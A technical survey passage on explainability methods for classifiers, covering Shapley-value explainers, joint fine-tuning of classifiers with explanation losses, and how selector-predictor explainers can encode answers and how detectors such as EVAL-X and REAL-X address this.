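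ViT Shapley needs three large networks: the classifier, the copy and the explainer. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) presents AutoGnothi, which replaces the copy and the explainer with two small side networks attached to the frozen classifier. Each side network reads the classifier's internal features block by block, typically at an eighth of their width, and has its own output layer. The side networks pass nothing back to the classifier, so its predictions can't change. The paper gives two reasons for freezing the classifier. Side networks need fewer computing resources, and after full fine-tuning researchers could no longer be sure they were explaining the same model, a problem the paper calls Theseus's Paradox.

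For a mid-sized transformer on Imagenette, the explainer has 2.4 million trainable weights instead of 104.7 million, and a prediction with its explanation takes 53 milliseconds instead of 95. Insertion was 0.987, compared with 0.984 for ViT Shapley, and deletion was 0.795, compared with 0.812. These differences are small relative to the variation between images. Small side networks seem to be necessary, since training only a new output head on the frozen classifier raised deletion, where lower is better, by 0.141.

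Covert and colleagues had reported a deletion score of 0.691 for ViT Shapley on the same dataset with a transformer of the same size. RISE, which averages over random masks, also scored worse in the later paper, at 0.896 instead of 0.860. The papers probably used different networks to make predictions for the masked images, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

AutoGnothi leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, but its explanations still come from a substitute model. The first side network learns to imitate f0 on masked inputs, and the explainer learns the Shapley values of that imitation. The quality of the imitation varies. On Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative, the classifier was right on 90.1 per cent of complete reviews, while its fully fine-tuned copy was right on 94.9 per cent of masked reviews and AutoGnothi's side network on 92.8 per cent. If these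 figures come from the same reviews, the full copy contradicted f0 on at least 4.8 per cent of them, although it was trained to agree.

Some later work builds Shapley values into the predictor. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes ViaSHAP, which computes Shapley values and predicts from them, so it needs no separate explainer. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) edits the weights of an existing classifier so that it also outputs explanations. Neither method directly explains a classifier that must stay unchanged, because ViaSHAP is a new predictor and the other method alters the existing one. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) keeps the separate explainer and extends it to neural operators, networks that turn one function into another, with training at several grid resolutions.

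### What the copy does to the explanation

Suppose that in f0's training data x1 always equals x2, because every patient with a lesion went to the scanner that prints the tag and nobody else did. Half of the scans show both and half show neither. For a scan with both, there are at least three ways to handle a hidden input:

| Hidden inputs | Score, nothing visible | Score, lesion visible | Score, tag visible | Score, both visible | Shapley values (lesion, tag) |
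|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0, set to 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 3) |
| f0, averaged over all patients | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |

Averaging over all patients halves both values, because it compares the scan with a typical one instead of a blank one, but the tag still counts three times as much. The copy removes that difference. It gives a blank scan a probability of 0.5, the average of f0's 0.88 and 0.12, which is a score of 0. Either visible input determines the other, so the copy gives 0.88, a score of 2, when it has just one of them. Whichever input is added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally.

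Any classifier that agrees with f0 on these two kinds of scan gets the same explanation from its copy. For example, a classifier with the score 4·x1 − 2 ignores the tag but also gives −2 and 2, so its copy also yields (1, 1). The classifier's own Shapley values, with hidden inputs set to 0, are (4, 0), which distinguish it from f0. A doctor who sees only the copy's explanation can't tell which classifier will miss lesions at a hospital whose scanner prints no tag. In real data, inputs rarely match perfectly, so copies usually keep some of the difference between the classifiers.

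The example also shows why FastSHAP needs the rule that the scores add up to v(all) − v(∅). Without it, the loss for the copy is lowest at (2, 2), not (1, 1). Jethani and colleagues did not enforce the rule in their image experiments, because the heatmaps were good without it, so their proof doesn't strictly cover those heatmaps.

Two inputs that each added 1 to the score independently would also get (1, 1). *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) proves that Shapley values of this kind cannot distinguish inputs that work together from inputs that duplicate each other. It suggests training an additive model, a sum of separate functions of each input, on the same data. If this model is much less accurate than the classifier, as it was on bird photographs, users should be wary of the Shapley values. The check wouldn't help the doctor, because f0's score is already a sum. f0 would pass, and the copy's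 explanation still wouldn't show the tag's threefold weight.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued for years over whether hidden inputs should depend on the visible ones, as they do in the copy, or vary independently of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two choices give the same Shapley values only when the inputs are independent of one another. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the user wants to learn.

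The case for being true to the model is that an explanation should credit only the inputs the model uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) was an early statement of this view. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the inputs being explained and filled in hidden inputs with values that depend on the visible ones, body mass index received credit because it correlates with the other inputs, although the model never used it.

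They also trained a model to predict loan defaults and let each applicant reset the highest-ranked features to their average values. Rankings that treated hidden inputs as independent lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is almost true by definition, because under that assumption the Shapley value of feature i in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, β_i·(x_i − μ_i). That is also how much the score drops when the applicant resets the feature.

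*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), however, objects that treating features as independent means evaluating the model on spliced examples that never occur, such as halves of two different handwritten digits. As Hase and colleagues argued, a model's output on such examples depends heavily on accidents of training. Giving credit to features the model doesn't use can even be useful. If a bank removes a sensitive attribute from its model but keeps features that stand in for it, an explanation that follows the data can reveal the model's indirect dependence on that attribute.

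To illustrate being true to the data, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Shapley values that followed the data recovered more of the 40 genes than values that treated genes as independent. But a different linear model, which spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with values that treated genes as independent. That model took seconds to fit, while the calculation that followed the data took six hours. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is better for most uses of explainable AI, where people want to understand the model itself.

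Jethani and colleagues make the copy their default because it needs only one evaluation per masked input and shows how the prediction depends on the information in each feature. Explanations that follow the data can be harder to learn. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for eight versions of Shapley values on tables of financial and medical data. They estimated the version that follows the data by weighted sampling instead of with a copy. Its explainer found the most important feature 63 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the version in which hidden inputs varied independently. They then tested the explanations with 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No version made decisions more accurate, but the one that follows the data raised the odds of higher confidence by 58 per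 cent compared with no explanation.

The FastSHAP objective works with either a fine-tuned copy or the original model. On bank marketing data, Jethani and colleagues trained explainers with a copy, with hidden inputs drawn independently, and with fixed replacement values. Competing methods needed at least 200 model evaluations to match any of these explainers. Someone who wants to know how f0 uses the tag can therefore train the explainer on f0's own outputs. f0 then has to score scans with a tag and no lesion, which never appeared in its training data but may well turn up at another hospital.

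## Fine-tuning the classifier and the explainer together

A fine-tuned copy is used only for inputs with parts missing, and f0 still makes the decisions. Joint fine-tuning updates f0 itself along with its explanations, and the tuned classifier, f1, replaces f0.

### The combined loss

Let w stand for the classifier's weights, θ for the explainer's weights and φ for the explanation. Training minimises

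L = T + λ · E

T is the task loss, usually the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. E, the explanation loss, is small when φ has a property the researchers want, such as a good insertion score. λ sets how much accuracy they will give up for it. The gradients are

dL/dθ = λ · ∂E/∂φ · ∂φ/∂θ

dL/dw = ∂T/∂w + λ · [ ∂E/∂f · ∂f/∂w + ∂E/∂φ · ∂φ/∂w ]

When the classifier is frozen, only the line for θ applies. Joint fine-tuning adds the line for w, and the two terms in its bracket lower E in different ways. The term with ∂f/∂w changes how the classifier responds to masked inputs, so the same heatmap can get a better score. The term with ∂φ/∂w changes the heatmap, and it appears only when the method calculates the explanation from the classifier, as Grad-CAM does. Such methods often have no θ, because they use a fixed formula instead of a trained explainer.

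If φ is itself a gradient, ∂f/∂x, then ∂φ/∂w is a second derivative, ∂²f/∂w∂x. It measures how the classifier's sensitivity to an input changes when a weight changes. Software can calculate it by differentiating the backward pass, which takes extra time and memory. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) combined four loss terms, one of which penalises large input gradients, and training took 2.1 times as long.

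Joint training can also be unstable, because the classifier used to evaluate the explanations keeps changing. The jointly trained version of *WeNLEX* (2026), a method that explains chest X-ray classifications in sentences, therefore evaluates them with a frozen copy of the classifier and refreshes the copy every 1,000 steps.

The two-input classifier illustrates the effect of the combined loss. Its score is w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 2, so the gradient of the score is (w1, w2), which starts at (1, 3). Suppose radiologists want the lesion to receive three quarters of the heatmap, so the explanation loss is E = (w1/(w1 + w2) − 3/4)². Suppose also that T keeps the predictions on the training scans equal to f0's, and that every training scan again has x1 = x2.

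At the start T is 0 and E is 0.25, so the whole gradient comes from E. The first step raises w1 by three times as much as it lowers w2. The sum of the weights is now too large, and T pulls it back towards 4. Both losses reach zero at w = (3, 1), which gives

f1 = sigmoid(3·x1 + x2 − 2)

| Scan | In the training data? | f0 | f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lesion nor tag | Yes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Lesion and tag | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
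| Lesion only | No | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Tag only | No | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Tuning leaves every prediction on the training scans unchanged, but the gradient goes from (1, 3) to (3, 1) and the heatmap now ranks the lesion first. That ranking is correct for the tuned model f1 but not for the original f0, which still misses a lesion when there is no tag.

The predictions can stay the same because x1 and x2 are always equal in the training scans, so the scans determine only the sum of the two weights.

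### Raising the scores of existing explanation methods

LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM are usually fixed tools that researchers apply to a finished classifier. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* reverses this. Its method, ID-ExpO, keeps the tool and tunes the classifier until the tool's heatmaps score well on insertion and deletion:

L = cross-entropy + λ1 · insertion penalty + λ2 · deletion penalty + λ3 · (size of the heatmap)²

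The insertion penalty averages −log p for the true class over the steps of the insertion test. The deletion penalty averages the log of the ratio of the class probability after deletion to the probability on the full image. Both penalties rank pixels by their heatmap values, and this ranking has no useful gradient because a pixel is either among the top s or not. ID-ExpO replaces the cut-off with a sigmoid centred between the s-th and the next highest value, so gradients can pass through the heatmap into the classifier. With LIME and KernelSHAP, they pass through a least-squares formula, and with Grad-CAM, they require second derivatives.

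Yoshikawa and Iwata, who developed ID-ExpO, used it to fine-tune a trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten categories. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the task loss alone. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Grad-CAM's insertion and deletion scores both improved for 57.8 per cent of images with ID-ExpO and 34.6 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. Both scores got worse for 6.9 per cent and 11.1 per cent, respectively. The heatmaps also did better on a test not used in training, which removes four random regions and checks whether the drop in confidence matches the regions' heatmap scores.

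Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning when the penalties covered the top half of the pixels. It fell when they covered only the top 30 per cent, and Yoshikawa and Iwata concluded that the lower limit forced the classifier to rely on too little of the image.

Some of the improvement may come from how the classifier responds to masked images, not from better heatmaps. Yoshikawa and Iwata note that their penalties work much like training on randomly masked images, which makes a classifier's predictions change less when parts of an image are missing. Such a classifier can reach a high probability from fewer pixels, so the insertion score can improve even if the heatmap stays the same. This robustness is a real property of f1 that f0 does not share.

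They also measured f1's accuracy, not how often it agrees with f0. If both classifiers are right on 90 per cent of images, they could still disagree on up to 20 per cent, because they may make mistakes on different images.

### Training the classifier to ignore irrelevant parts

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, blame unfaithful heatmaps partly on how classifiers respond to masked images. If painting over the sky changes a cow-versus-camel classifier's prediction, a method that scores features by erasing them may wrongly mark the sky as important.

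Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), tunes the classifier so that erasing irrelevant parts has no effect. Nobody knows in advance which parts are irrelevant, so DiET alternates between two problems. With m for the mask and x̃ for the masked image, it minimises

mask step: size of m + λ1 · |f1(x) − f1(x̃)|

classifier step: |f1(x) − f1(x̃)| + λ2 · |f0(x) − f1(x)|

DiET starts training with f1 equal to f0 and nothing hidden. The mask step searches for the smallest part of each image that preserves f1's output. DiET then rounds the mask so that each part is fully visible or fully hidden, and tunes f1 to give the same output with and without the hidden parts. These steps repeat, hiding a little more each time. The λ2 term keeps f1's predictions close to f0's. DiET optimises a mask for each image directly, without an explainer network. Some other methods train a selector together with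 a new predictor, and the selection can then reveal the answer to the predictor.

The team tested DiET on three image datasets with ResNet-18 classifiers. Hard MNIST places a handwritten digit among smaller digits and noise. For the chest X-rays, they added a barely visible patch of noise to every healthy image. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0, which showed that f0 relied on the patch alone. For CelebA, the classifier sorted photographs of faces by hair colour. The overlap scores below compare each heatmap with the true digit or patch, where 1 is a perfect match.

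| Measure | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 | unknown truth |
| Overlap, FullGrad (next best) | 0.389 | 0.528 | unknown truth |
| Overlap, Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 | unknown truth |
| f1 agrees with f0, full images | 99.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| f1 on masked images agrees with f0 on full images | 98.7% | 100% | 97.5% |

The X-ray result is the best evidence here that an explanation from a tuned classifier can also describe the original classifier, f0. The flipped patches showed what f0 used, and DiET's masks marked it. Hard MNIST is weaker evidence because its true mask covers the pixels that determine the label, which may not be the pixels f0 used.

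Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier of this robust kind recovers the true mask if the data contain no redundant evidence. The lesion and the tag are redundant, because each is enough to predict the other. If the mask may keep only one input, DiET would hide the lesion, since hiding it changes f0's output less than hiding the tag does. The classifier step would then lead to f1 = sigmoid(4·x2 − 2), which agrees with f0 on every training scan and correctly ranks the tag first, but gives the lesion no weight. For a scan with a lesion and no tag, f1 outputs 0.12 and f0 outputs 0.27.

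### Classifiers that a simple model can match

Another approach trains a complex network f together with a simple surrogate g. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos, in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, use a linear model as g, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. Both models train from scratch on the loss

L = α · task loss + (1 − α) · (f(x) − g(x))²

The squared term moves g towards f, as in ordinary surrogate fitting, but also moves f towards g. It therefore penalizes the network for anything a linear model cannot reproduce.

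They tested this on five tables of data. Adult is a classification task with 14 features per person, and California Housing is a task of predicting a number from 8 features:

| Measure | Network and surrogate trained separately | Trained together, α = 0.1 | Trained together, α = 0.9 | Linear model trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy of the predictor | 0.850 | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.824 |
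| Adult, R² between network and surrogate | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.73 | n/a |
| Housing, squared error of the predictor | 0.237 | 0.403 | 0.204 | 0.410 |
| Housing, squared gap between network and surrogate | 0.199 | 0.0006 | 0.152 | n/a |

R² measures how much of the variation in the network's predictions the surrogate reproduces, and 1 is a perfect match. With α = 0.1, the surrogate matches the Adult network almost perfectly, but the network has lost more than half of its advantage over a linear model. On Housing, the network has lost nearly all of that advantage, and the surrogate is faithful mainly because the network has become almost linear. With α = 0.9, the penalty is mild, and on Housing both the network's accuracy and the match with the surrogate improve a little.

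The results also carried over to LIME, whose local linear models usually fitted the jointly trained networks better. On the smaller Titanic dataset, though, LIME fitted the jointly trained network worse than the separately trained one at several values of α.

In experiments with regression networks, Eshbaugh (2025, *Faithful to What?*) found that a surrogate could match a network with a high R² and still miss whatever made the network better than simpler models. In several cases the surrogate predicted the data less accurately than a linear model trained on them directly. A joint loss rewards a close match between surrogate and network, so researchers who use one should also report how much the network still outperforms a linear model.

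### Graph networks that start from a trained model

Miao, Liu and Li argue in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) that leaving the classifier unchanged is one cause of bad explanations. They study graphs, such as molecules, in which bonds link atoms. A classifier trained on whole molecules may respond badly to the fragments an explainer selects, and its gradients can then mislead the explainer. Training the explainer further may make the explanations worse. On Mutag, a set of molecules, two post-hoc explainers picked good fragments in their first 5 to 10 passes through the data and worse ones later, although their training loss kept falling. Results also varied widely with the classifier's random starting weights.

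Their alternative, graph stochastic attention (GSAT), gives each link a probability p of staying in the graph. A random draw removes some links, and the classifier predicts from the rest. The loss is

L = cross-entropy + β · Σ over links KL( p ‖ r )

The KL term pulls p, the probability of keeping a link, towards a fixed rate r, usually 0.7, so by default the classifier loses about 30 per cent of the links at random. Cross-entropy pushes p towards 1 for links whose removal harms the prediction, and the links with the highest p form the explanation. The explainer and the classifier share one network apart from their last layers, so tuning one changes the other.

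GSAT can start from a trained classifier f0. With one common network design, GSAT started this way scored 76.2 at predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV, close to the ordinary network's 76.7. Miao and colleagues also used synthetic graphs in which a small pattern determines the class and the background is misleading. In the hardest version, GSAT's link probabilities separated the pattern from the background with a score of 83.6 when it started from a trained network and 72.0 when it started from scratch (50 is chance).

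The same tuned network classified only 39.7 per cent of those graphs correctly, compared with 38.6 per cent for the ordinary network and about 33 per cent for guessing among three classes. The highlighted links were usually the right ones even though the network misclassified most of the graphs. The explanation score measures how well the links match the known pattern, not whether the classifier uses them, so a high score may have little to do with the classifier's decisions. Both the explanations and the accuracy were better with a more powerful network design.

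### Heatmaps that move without the classifier's reasons

The same gap can appear with images. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on 3,064 MRI slices, once with the task loss alone and once with an added Grad-CAM loss. The added loss is lower when the heatmap of a flipped or cropped image matches the original image's heatmap after the same flip or crop. It does not use the outlines of the tumours.

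With the added loss, the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36.0 per cent of slices, up from 27.2, and accuracy rose from 93.6 to 94.9 per cent. Of the three faithfulness scores, insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and one that removes whole regions stayed at 0.57. Earlier research had shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from cues outside the tumour. The heatmaps therefore moved towards the tumour, but there is no clear evidence that the predictions came to depend on it more. The experiment used a single random seed, and the differences in the faithfulness scores were no larger than the variation between test groups.

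Researchers have even shifted gradient explanations deliberately with little or no loss of accuracy.

Tuning can also change what the classifier relies on, and so its accuracy on unusual inputs. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) fine-tune vision transformers trained on ImageNet, using only 1,500 images. A language model proposes visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and another tool finds the image regions that show them. Fine-tuning raises the classifier's relevance scores inside these regions and lowers them elsewhere. The tuned classifiers largely kept their accuracy on ordinary images and did better on five sets of unusual ones, including sketches and objects in odd positions.

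Without a loss term for the predictions, accuracy dropped severely, while the heatmaps came to closely resemble the target regions. Elisha and colleagues say the term they added keeps the tuned model consistent with the original model, f0. As written, though, the term's target is the class the tuned model currently predicts, not a stored prediction from f0, so if a prediction changes during training, the term reinforces the new one.

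f1's better answers on sketches help anyone who uses it, but they are also evidence that f1 works differently from f0. f1's heatmaps are therefore a poor guide to why f0 failed on those sketches.

### The model in use and the model under audit

In their 2024 paper, Madsen and colleagues defend joint optimisation because its explanations are no longer post-hoc. Training shapes the classifier so that the explanation method works on it, which gives more reason to expect faithful explanations than applying the same method to a classifier trained without joint optimisation. The approach also needs no special architecture, so an organisation can keep the general-purpose network it already uses. They add that the explanation loss has to measure faithfulness correctly and that the explanations have to stay faithful on unusual inputs.

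This defence is sound if the hospital retires f0 and installs f1, which also catches lesions on scans without a tag.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the idea further by building interpretability into training from the beginning. Their language model, Steerling-8B, passes its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can understand. Training also hides words at random, so a missing word is a familiar input. The model scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because training never produces a separate f0, there is no original model for the explanations to misdescribe. But the method can't explain a model that someone else has already trained.

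An audit, by contrast, has to explain decisions that f0 has already made. Suppose a patient asks why f0 missed their lesion. The scan showed a lesion and no tag, and f0 gave it 0.27. f1 gives the same scan 0.73, so it doesn't reproduce the decision the auditor needs to explain. Its heatmap would suggest that the system relies mainly on lesions, but f0 missed this one because the tag was absent. Making f1 more accurate, or its heatmaps more faithful to f1, would not fix this.

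*Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) makes the general objection that a substitute model can perform almost as well as the original and still reason differently, so explanations should preferably stay faithful to the original. If a substitute is unavoidable, researchers have to make sure the two models are similar enough.

### Measuring the distance between f0 and f1

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open language models can explain closed ones, compares models at three levels: their predictions, the importance they give to each input under the same perturbations, and their internal mechanisms. Anyone who tunes a classifier has the weights of both the original (f0) and the tuned version (f1), so they can make all three comparisons.

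For predictions, researchers should report the share of inputs on which f1 and f0 agree, the largest differences in probability, and the kinds of input on which the two disagree. Average agreement can hide a serious difference. DiET's 99.6 per cent agreement on Hard MNIST means that f1 and f0 disagree on one image in 250. If one patient in 250 had a lesion and no tag, a classifier could disagree with f0 about every such patient and still reach 99.6 per cent agreement.

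Researchers should report the same figures for unusual inputs, such as images with parts hidden, scans from other hospitals, and combinations of features that are rare in the training data. In the two-input example, f1 agrees with f0 on every ordinary scan and on none of the scans that show only a lesion or only a tag. Measuring agreement only on ordinary scans would make the two classifiers look the same.

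The simplest way to check the explanations is to apply the same method to both classifiers and compare the heatmaps. A stricter check is to test f1's heatmaps on f0. On a scan with both lesion and tag, a heatmap that ranks the lesion first has a comprehensiveness of 0.61 on f1, because hiding the lesion lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27. On f0 the same heatmap scores only 0.15. Bhalla and colleagues ran a test of this kind by hiding the parts that DiET's heatmaps ranked lowest and measuring f0's performance. DiET's heatmaps generally did better than gradient-based ones even on f0, so they described something the two classifiers shared.

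## How an explainer can smuggle the answer into its explanation

A jointly tuned classifier such as f1 still receives the complete input. In other methods, one network, the selector, picks a few features of the input, such as pixels or words, and a second network, the predictor, makes the decision from those features alone. The selected features serve as the explanation.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which picks the same number of features for every input. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary between inputs. Both methods train the selector and the predictor together. Hidden features can still affect the answer even though the predictor never receives them, because the selector does receive them and its choice of features can reveal the answer. Researchers call this encoding, meaning that an explanation passes on the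 answer through which features it shows rather than through what those features contain.

### How a position comes to name a class

Training maximises

J(θ, w) = average over x and S of [ log q(y | x_S; w) − λ · |S| ]

A selector with weights θ picks a set of features S for the input x, and a predictor with weights w uses only S to assign a probability q to the target class y. INVASE adds a penalty of λ for each selected feature, while L2X fixes the number of features in advance. Because each feature is either selected or left out, L2X uses a smooth approximation of the selection during training, and INVASE estimates the gradient from randomly drawn selections.

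Suppose the inputs are 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, the selector may show the predictor only one pixel, and a special marker replaces the others. Early in training, the selector's choices are nearly random, and it happens to show pixel 310 a little more often for sevens than for other digits. The predictor's gradient then raises the probability of "7" whenever pixel 310 is visible, whatever the pixel contains. This makes pixel 310 a better choice for sevens, so the selector's gradient makes the selector show it for them more often, which strengthens the link. Other pixels come to stand for other digits in the same way. In the end, the selector classifies the digit and encodes its answer in the position of the visible pixel, which may be part of the black background, and the predictor only maps the ten positions back to ten digits.

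Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), some of whom also worked on FastSHAP, proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that the objective favours very small selections of this kind. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input fully determines the label, that the number of classes is no larger than the number of features, and that the penalty grows with the number of visible features. Under these conditions, the best selector and predictor show at most one feature per input.

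The proof counts the messages that a selection of features can encode. Showing one feature out of D can encode D different messages, and K of them are enough to identify every one of K classes. A predictor that has learned the code is always right, so no other solution can be more accurate, and any solution that shows more features incurs a higher penalty. The team also extended the argument to uncertain labels, where the selection has to encode a set of probabilities. Choosing two pixels out of 784 gives 306,936 possible pairs, enough to encode very fine differences in those probabilities.

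The lemma's first condition may fail for real labels, which are often noisy. It always holds for a classifier's predicted class, because the input determines the prediction. The lemma therefore applies most directly when the aim is to explain a classifier.

The lemma doesn't say that the single feature must be a code, since one feature is sometimes a good explanation. The decisions of f0 depend only on the tag, so a selector that always shows the tag lets the predictor get every decision right. But the predictor is trying to match f0's probabilities, and the tag alone gives only averages: 0.81 with a tag and 0.19 without one, if the four kinds of scan are equally common. A code does better:

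| Scan | f0's probability of disease | What the selector shows | Answer of a predictor that knows the code | Probability implied by the visible value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lesion nor tag | 0.12 | Nothing | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Lesion only | 0.27 | Tag = 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Tag only | 0.73 | Lesion = 0 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Lesion and tag | 0.88 | Tag = 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The code reproduces f0 exactly and shows fewer features on average, so it does better on both parts of the objective. For the third scan, the doctor learns that the patient probably has the disease and that the reason is a missing lesion.

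### Features that only decide which rule applies

Joint training also tends to leave out features that Jethani and colleagues call control flow. Their example is a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a protein in the blood, rises when the heart is injured. If it is high, images of the heart are the most useful for predicting the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can check the troponin value and then show only the heart images or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer which rule to apply from the type of image it receives, so showing troponin too would add a penalty of λ without improving the prediction.

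Their Lemma 2 generalises this. If each rule uses a different set of features, the visible set identifies the rule, and the best solution under the size penalty omits every feature that only chooses between rules. The reader then cannot tell why the model used one image and not the other.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with 11 random features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of two formulas gives the probability of the label. The eleventh feature matters in every case, but L2X selected it in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. They suggest the rates were above zero because INVASE's training stopped short of the optimum and L2X, which selects a fixed number of features, sometimes had room for an extra one.

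### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues detect codes with a separate network, EVAL-X, that evaluates the selections after training. They train it to predict the label from inputs whose features are each shown or hidden by a coin flip. Because these masks are independent of the label, the network can learn only from what the visible features contain, not from which ones are visible. With ideal training, it gives the probabilities in the last column of the table above. For that code, it would get two of the four scans right and one wrong, and would be undecided about the other. If the selector always showed the tag, EVAL-X would get all four right.

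Their explanation method, REAL-X, builds the same idea into training. The predictor learns only from random masks, and the selector learns to pick a small set of features that lets this predictor give the right answer. The selector's choices never update the predictor, so the predictor can't learn a code from them. Training the predictor first and the selector afterwards worked about as well. On the synthetic data, REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE (10.7 per cent of its selections on the first dataset, against 1.3 per cent).

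The main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each method, the team chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5 per cent of a network that received whole images, which scored 97.8 per cent. They also built BASE-X, which trains like REAL-X except that its predictor learns jointly with the selector:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy when EVAL-X judges the same selections |
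|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy with a single pixel per image. EVAL-X scored 11.4 per cent on those pixels, which is what it would score by answering "1", the most common digit in the test set, for every image. The pixels' contents therefore gave it almost no information. The cause of INVASE's drop is less clear, because INVASE showed much the same pixels for every digit, which the team attributed to poor optimisation. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative, because joint training is the main difference between them.

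REAL-X also lost 7 points, although its predictor and EVAL-X are trained in the same way and would be identical if training were perfect. The most likely reason is that the two networks make different mistakes, and REAL-X's selector had learned to benefit from its own predictor's mistakes.

On the synthetic data, the team checked EVAL-X by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible sets of visible features and using those networks to judge the selections. EVAL-X's scores were slightly too low, but REAL-X ranked first under both methods. This check isn't feasible on images, which have far too many possible sets of pixels.

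The team also used 5,600 chest X-rays, about half showing an enlarged heart and the rest normal. With their own predictors, L2X and BASE-X reached 75.0 and 74.3 per cent accuracy, close to the 78.0 per cent of a network given whole images. EVAL-X's accuracy on the same selections was 54.0 and 51.7 per cent, little better than guessing. Its accuracy was 52.3 per cent for INVASE, and REAL-X did best. Two radiologists, who didn't know which method had made each selection, then ranked the methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the visible regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

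The radiologists' ranking measures how plausible the selections looked to doctors, not how faithful they were to the model. It is good evidence that the other methods' selections were useless to a doctor. REAL-X's selections mostly followed the edges of the heart, where a doctor would look.

### Explanations that pass EVAL-X and still contain the answer

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows that EVAL-X scores can be inflated, as can comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The paper uses movie reviews that a classifier labelled positive or negative with 92.5 per cent accuracy, and treats a fall of more than 10 points under EVAL-X as a sign of encoding.

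Their first recipe takes the classifier's predicted label for a review and uses nothing else from the classifier. For each word in the review, it divides the word's frequency in training reviews with that label by its frequency in training reviews with the other label, then shows the words with the highest ratios. EVAL-X was right on 61.5 per cent of reviews when given one such word, 83.7 per cent with ten and 92.4 per cent with a hundred, and the explanations passed from ten words upwards.

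The second recipe queries EVAL-X directly. If the team knows its weights, they can try the review's words one at a time and show any word for which EVAL-X gives the wanted label, so a single word is enough for a perfect match. Without the weights, the team trained four imitations of EVAL-X and chose words by their majority vote. With 50 words, the real EVAL-X was right 83.0 per cent of the time, just enough to pass.

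Words that occur mostly in negative reviews are evidence that a review is negative, so EVAL-X is right to score them well. But most reviews contain words typical of both positive and negative reviews, and the recipe shows the kind that fits a decision already made. It also ignores which words the classifier used. EVAL-X measures whether the visible words predict the label, so passing it can't show that an explanation describes the classifier.

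### A definition of encoding and a stricter detector

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the intuition into a condition that researchers can test. Ranganath was also one of the developers of REAL-X. Let v be the set of features an explanation shows and a their values. The explanation encodes if, for a share of inputs greater than zero,

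P(y | x_v = a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

If the two sides are equal, the choice of v adds no information about the label beyond what the visible values give. In the code for f0, a visible "lesion = 0" implies a probability of 0.43, but knowing that the selector chose to show it raises the probability to 0.73, so the explanation encodes. A selector that always shows the tag can't encode, because its choice never varies.

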